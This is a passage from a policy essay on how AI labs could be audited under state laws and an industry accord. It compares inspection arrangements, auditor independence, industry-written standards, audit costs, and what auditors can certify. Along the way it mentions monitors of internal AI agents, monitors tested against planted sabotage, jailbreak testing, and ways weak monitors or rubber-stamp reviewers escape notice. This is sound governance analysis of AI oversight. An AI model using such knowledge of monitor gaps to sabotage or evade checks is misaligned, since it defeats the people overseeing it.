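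To act on that warning, officials would have to use an existing power, such as export controls. They would then face the same problem as in the Fable case, where the government hadn't said in advance what would count as a failure. A reporting system could still be useful, but labs will be reluctant to report a jailbreak promptly if they can't predict whether the government will ask for a fix or shut down the model.

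### How each would check the same rule

Suppose a rule requires a lab to monitor every AI agent it uses internally and to have a person review each serious alert within 24 hours. Auditors, embedded evaluators and industry self-regulatory bodies could all check whether the lab complies, but in different ways.

| Arrangement | How an inspector would check the rule | What the inspector could miss | After a bad result |
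|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | Compare a sample of the year's alerts with the times when staff reviewed them | A monitor so weak that it raised few alerts | The state can seek a penalty if the lab broke the law |
| State-recognised verifier | Test the monitor against the verifier's own standard | Anything the standard leaves out | The lab could lose its certificate |
| Embedded evaluator | Watch alerts arrive and see how staff respond | Agents on systems the lab doesn't show | The lab decides, under the present pledges |
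| Industry regulator | Inspect every member against the same rules | Weaknesses that all the members share | A fine, suspension or expulsion |
| White House Accord | Have the lab's auditor assess whether its controls work as intended | Controls that the lab designed to do very little | The accord sets no penalty |

Embedded evaluators are the most likely to notice something unexpected, such as staff who approve alerts without reading them. Annual audits have the firmest legal backing of the arrangements now in place. A legislature could combine the two by giving embedded evaluators a legal right of access and having a separate auditor check their work periodically.

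### Auditors who depend on the labs

An auditor that wants a lab to hire it again has a reason to be lenient. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the Illinois bill barred financial ties between auditor and developer, apart from the fee, and prohibited fees that depend on the results. Those rules addressed the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor with five equal clients would still lose a fifth of its income if one left.

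The state could remove much of this pressure by choosing the auditor itself. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the Act, so it could fund audits the same way. It could also inspect the auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

Auditors with no connection to the labs would be harder to find, since few people have worked on frontier safety anywhere else. An auditor may be reluctant to embarrass former colleagues or a company that might later hire them.

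Excluding everyone who has worked at a lab would probably leave too few auditors who know where to look for problems. A better rule would stop people from auditing a recent employer, make them sell any shares in it, and make them wait before returning to work there. Universities and ordinary computer security firms could also supply people for work that doesn't require experience training models, such as checking whether a lab sealed off its test environment.

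### Standards written by the companies they bind

If labs write the standards for their own audits, they will probably choose ones they already meet, and an audit could then officially approve common practice. The accord makes this likely because the companies will set the standards and best practices at their own meetings, with no guaranteed place for outsiders. The Cato Institute, which likes the accord overall, also objects that smaller and future labs have no say in rules that a court might treat as the industry standard.

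Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its rules that they serve the industry instead of the public. A lab's support for a law isn't enough to show capture. OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework of the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A large company might support the framework because it requires little, or because the company would prefer one set of rules to fifty.

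The Illinois amendments are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic raised concerns about the bill, and lawmakers then clarified the auditors' qualifications and added protection for proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5. But Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and the group Secure AI had raised concerns too. Some of the changes, such as clearer qualifications, could improve the audits.

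Companies need to take part in setting standards because they know things that nobody else does. The risk is that no participant will have both the knowledge and the incentive to disagree. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about climate standards, proposes that no single interest should dominate a standards body and that industry shouldn't choose the members who represent everyone else. It also calls for these bodies to disclose their funding and explain why they rejected particular comments. These conditions would be easy to attach to the accord's meetings. FINRA has a similar protection, since its board must have more public members than industry members.

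American competition law usually lets rivals agree on technical safety standards, but agreements to hold back products face much closer scrutiny. Six labs could probably agree lawfully on how to measure jailbreaks. If they agreed not to release any models until June, a court might treat them as a cartel, even if their motive was safety. A legislature could solve this by setting the release date itself or giving an agency the power to do so, because the labs would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

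### What the audits cost

Audits cost large companies a smaller share of their revenue than small ones. If a thorough audit cost $5 million a year, a hypothetical figure, it would take 1 per cent of revenue at a developer earning $500 million a year and 0.01 per cent at one earning $50 billion. A small lab might also have to take engineers away from their work to answer the auditor's questions.

The Illinois revenue threshold protects start-ups from this cost, so the burden is heaviest for developers just above the threshold. The state could start them on a shorter audit and add requirements as they grow. That would also make better use of the few available auditors. However, a small developer with a very dangerous model might need the full audit immediately.

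### What an auditor can certify without a standard

The Illinois law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which mainly govern how an auditor collects and weighs evidence. They don't set technical requirements, such as how often a monitor may miss sabotage or how hard a model should be to jailbreak.

A recent British reform shows how accountants deal with a similar gap. Since January 2026, the boards of companies that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code have had to state whether their company's "material controls" are effective. Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements* explains that the code doesn't define a material control, so each board draws up its own list. The company's auditor only checks whether the board's statement seriously conflicts with the accounts or with something learned during the audit, and doesn't have to give an opinion on whether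 the controls work.

American auditors give an opinion on the financial controls of many large listed companies. They can do this because accounting rules define correct accounts, so auditors know what the controls are supposed to achieve. AI has no equivalent definition of a safe enough model.

An AI auditor can still certify quite a lot:

| Statement in an audit report (invented examples) | Can an auditor certify it now? |
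|---|---|
| "The lab monitored 97 per cent of its agents' sessions in March." | Yes, if the logs are complete |
| "The lab followed its safety framework." | Yes, where the framework makes specific promises |
| "The monitor caught 88 of 100 planted acts of sabotage." | Yes, if the report describes the test |
| "Testers spent $10,000 without finding a universal jailbreak." | Yes, for the methods they used |
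| "The lab's safeguards are adequate." | Only as a personal judgement |
| "The model won't cause a catastrophe." | No |

A regulator should therefore be wary of a report that gives only an overall pass. If an auditor writes only that the safeguards are adequate, readers can't tell whether the monitor caught 88 acts of sabotage or 60. If the report gives the number and describes the test, other experts can judge whether the test was too easy, and a legislature can decide whether catching 88 is good enough.
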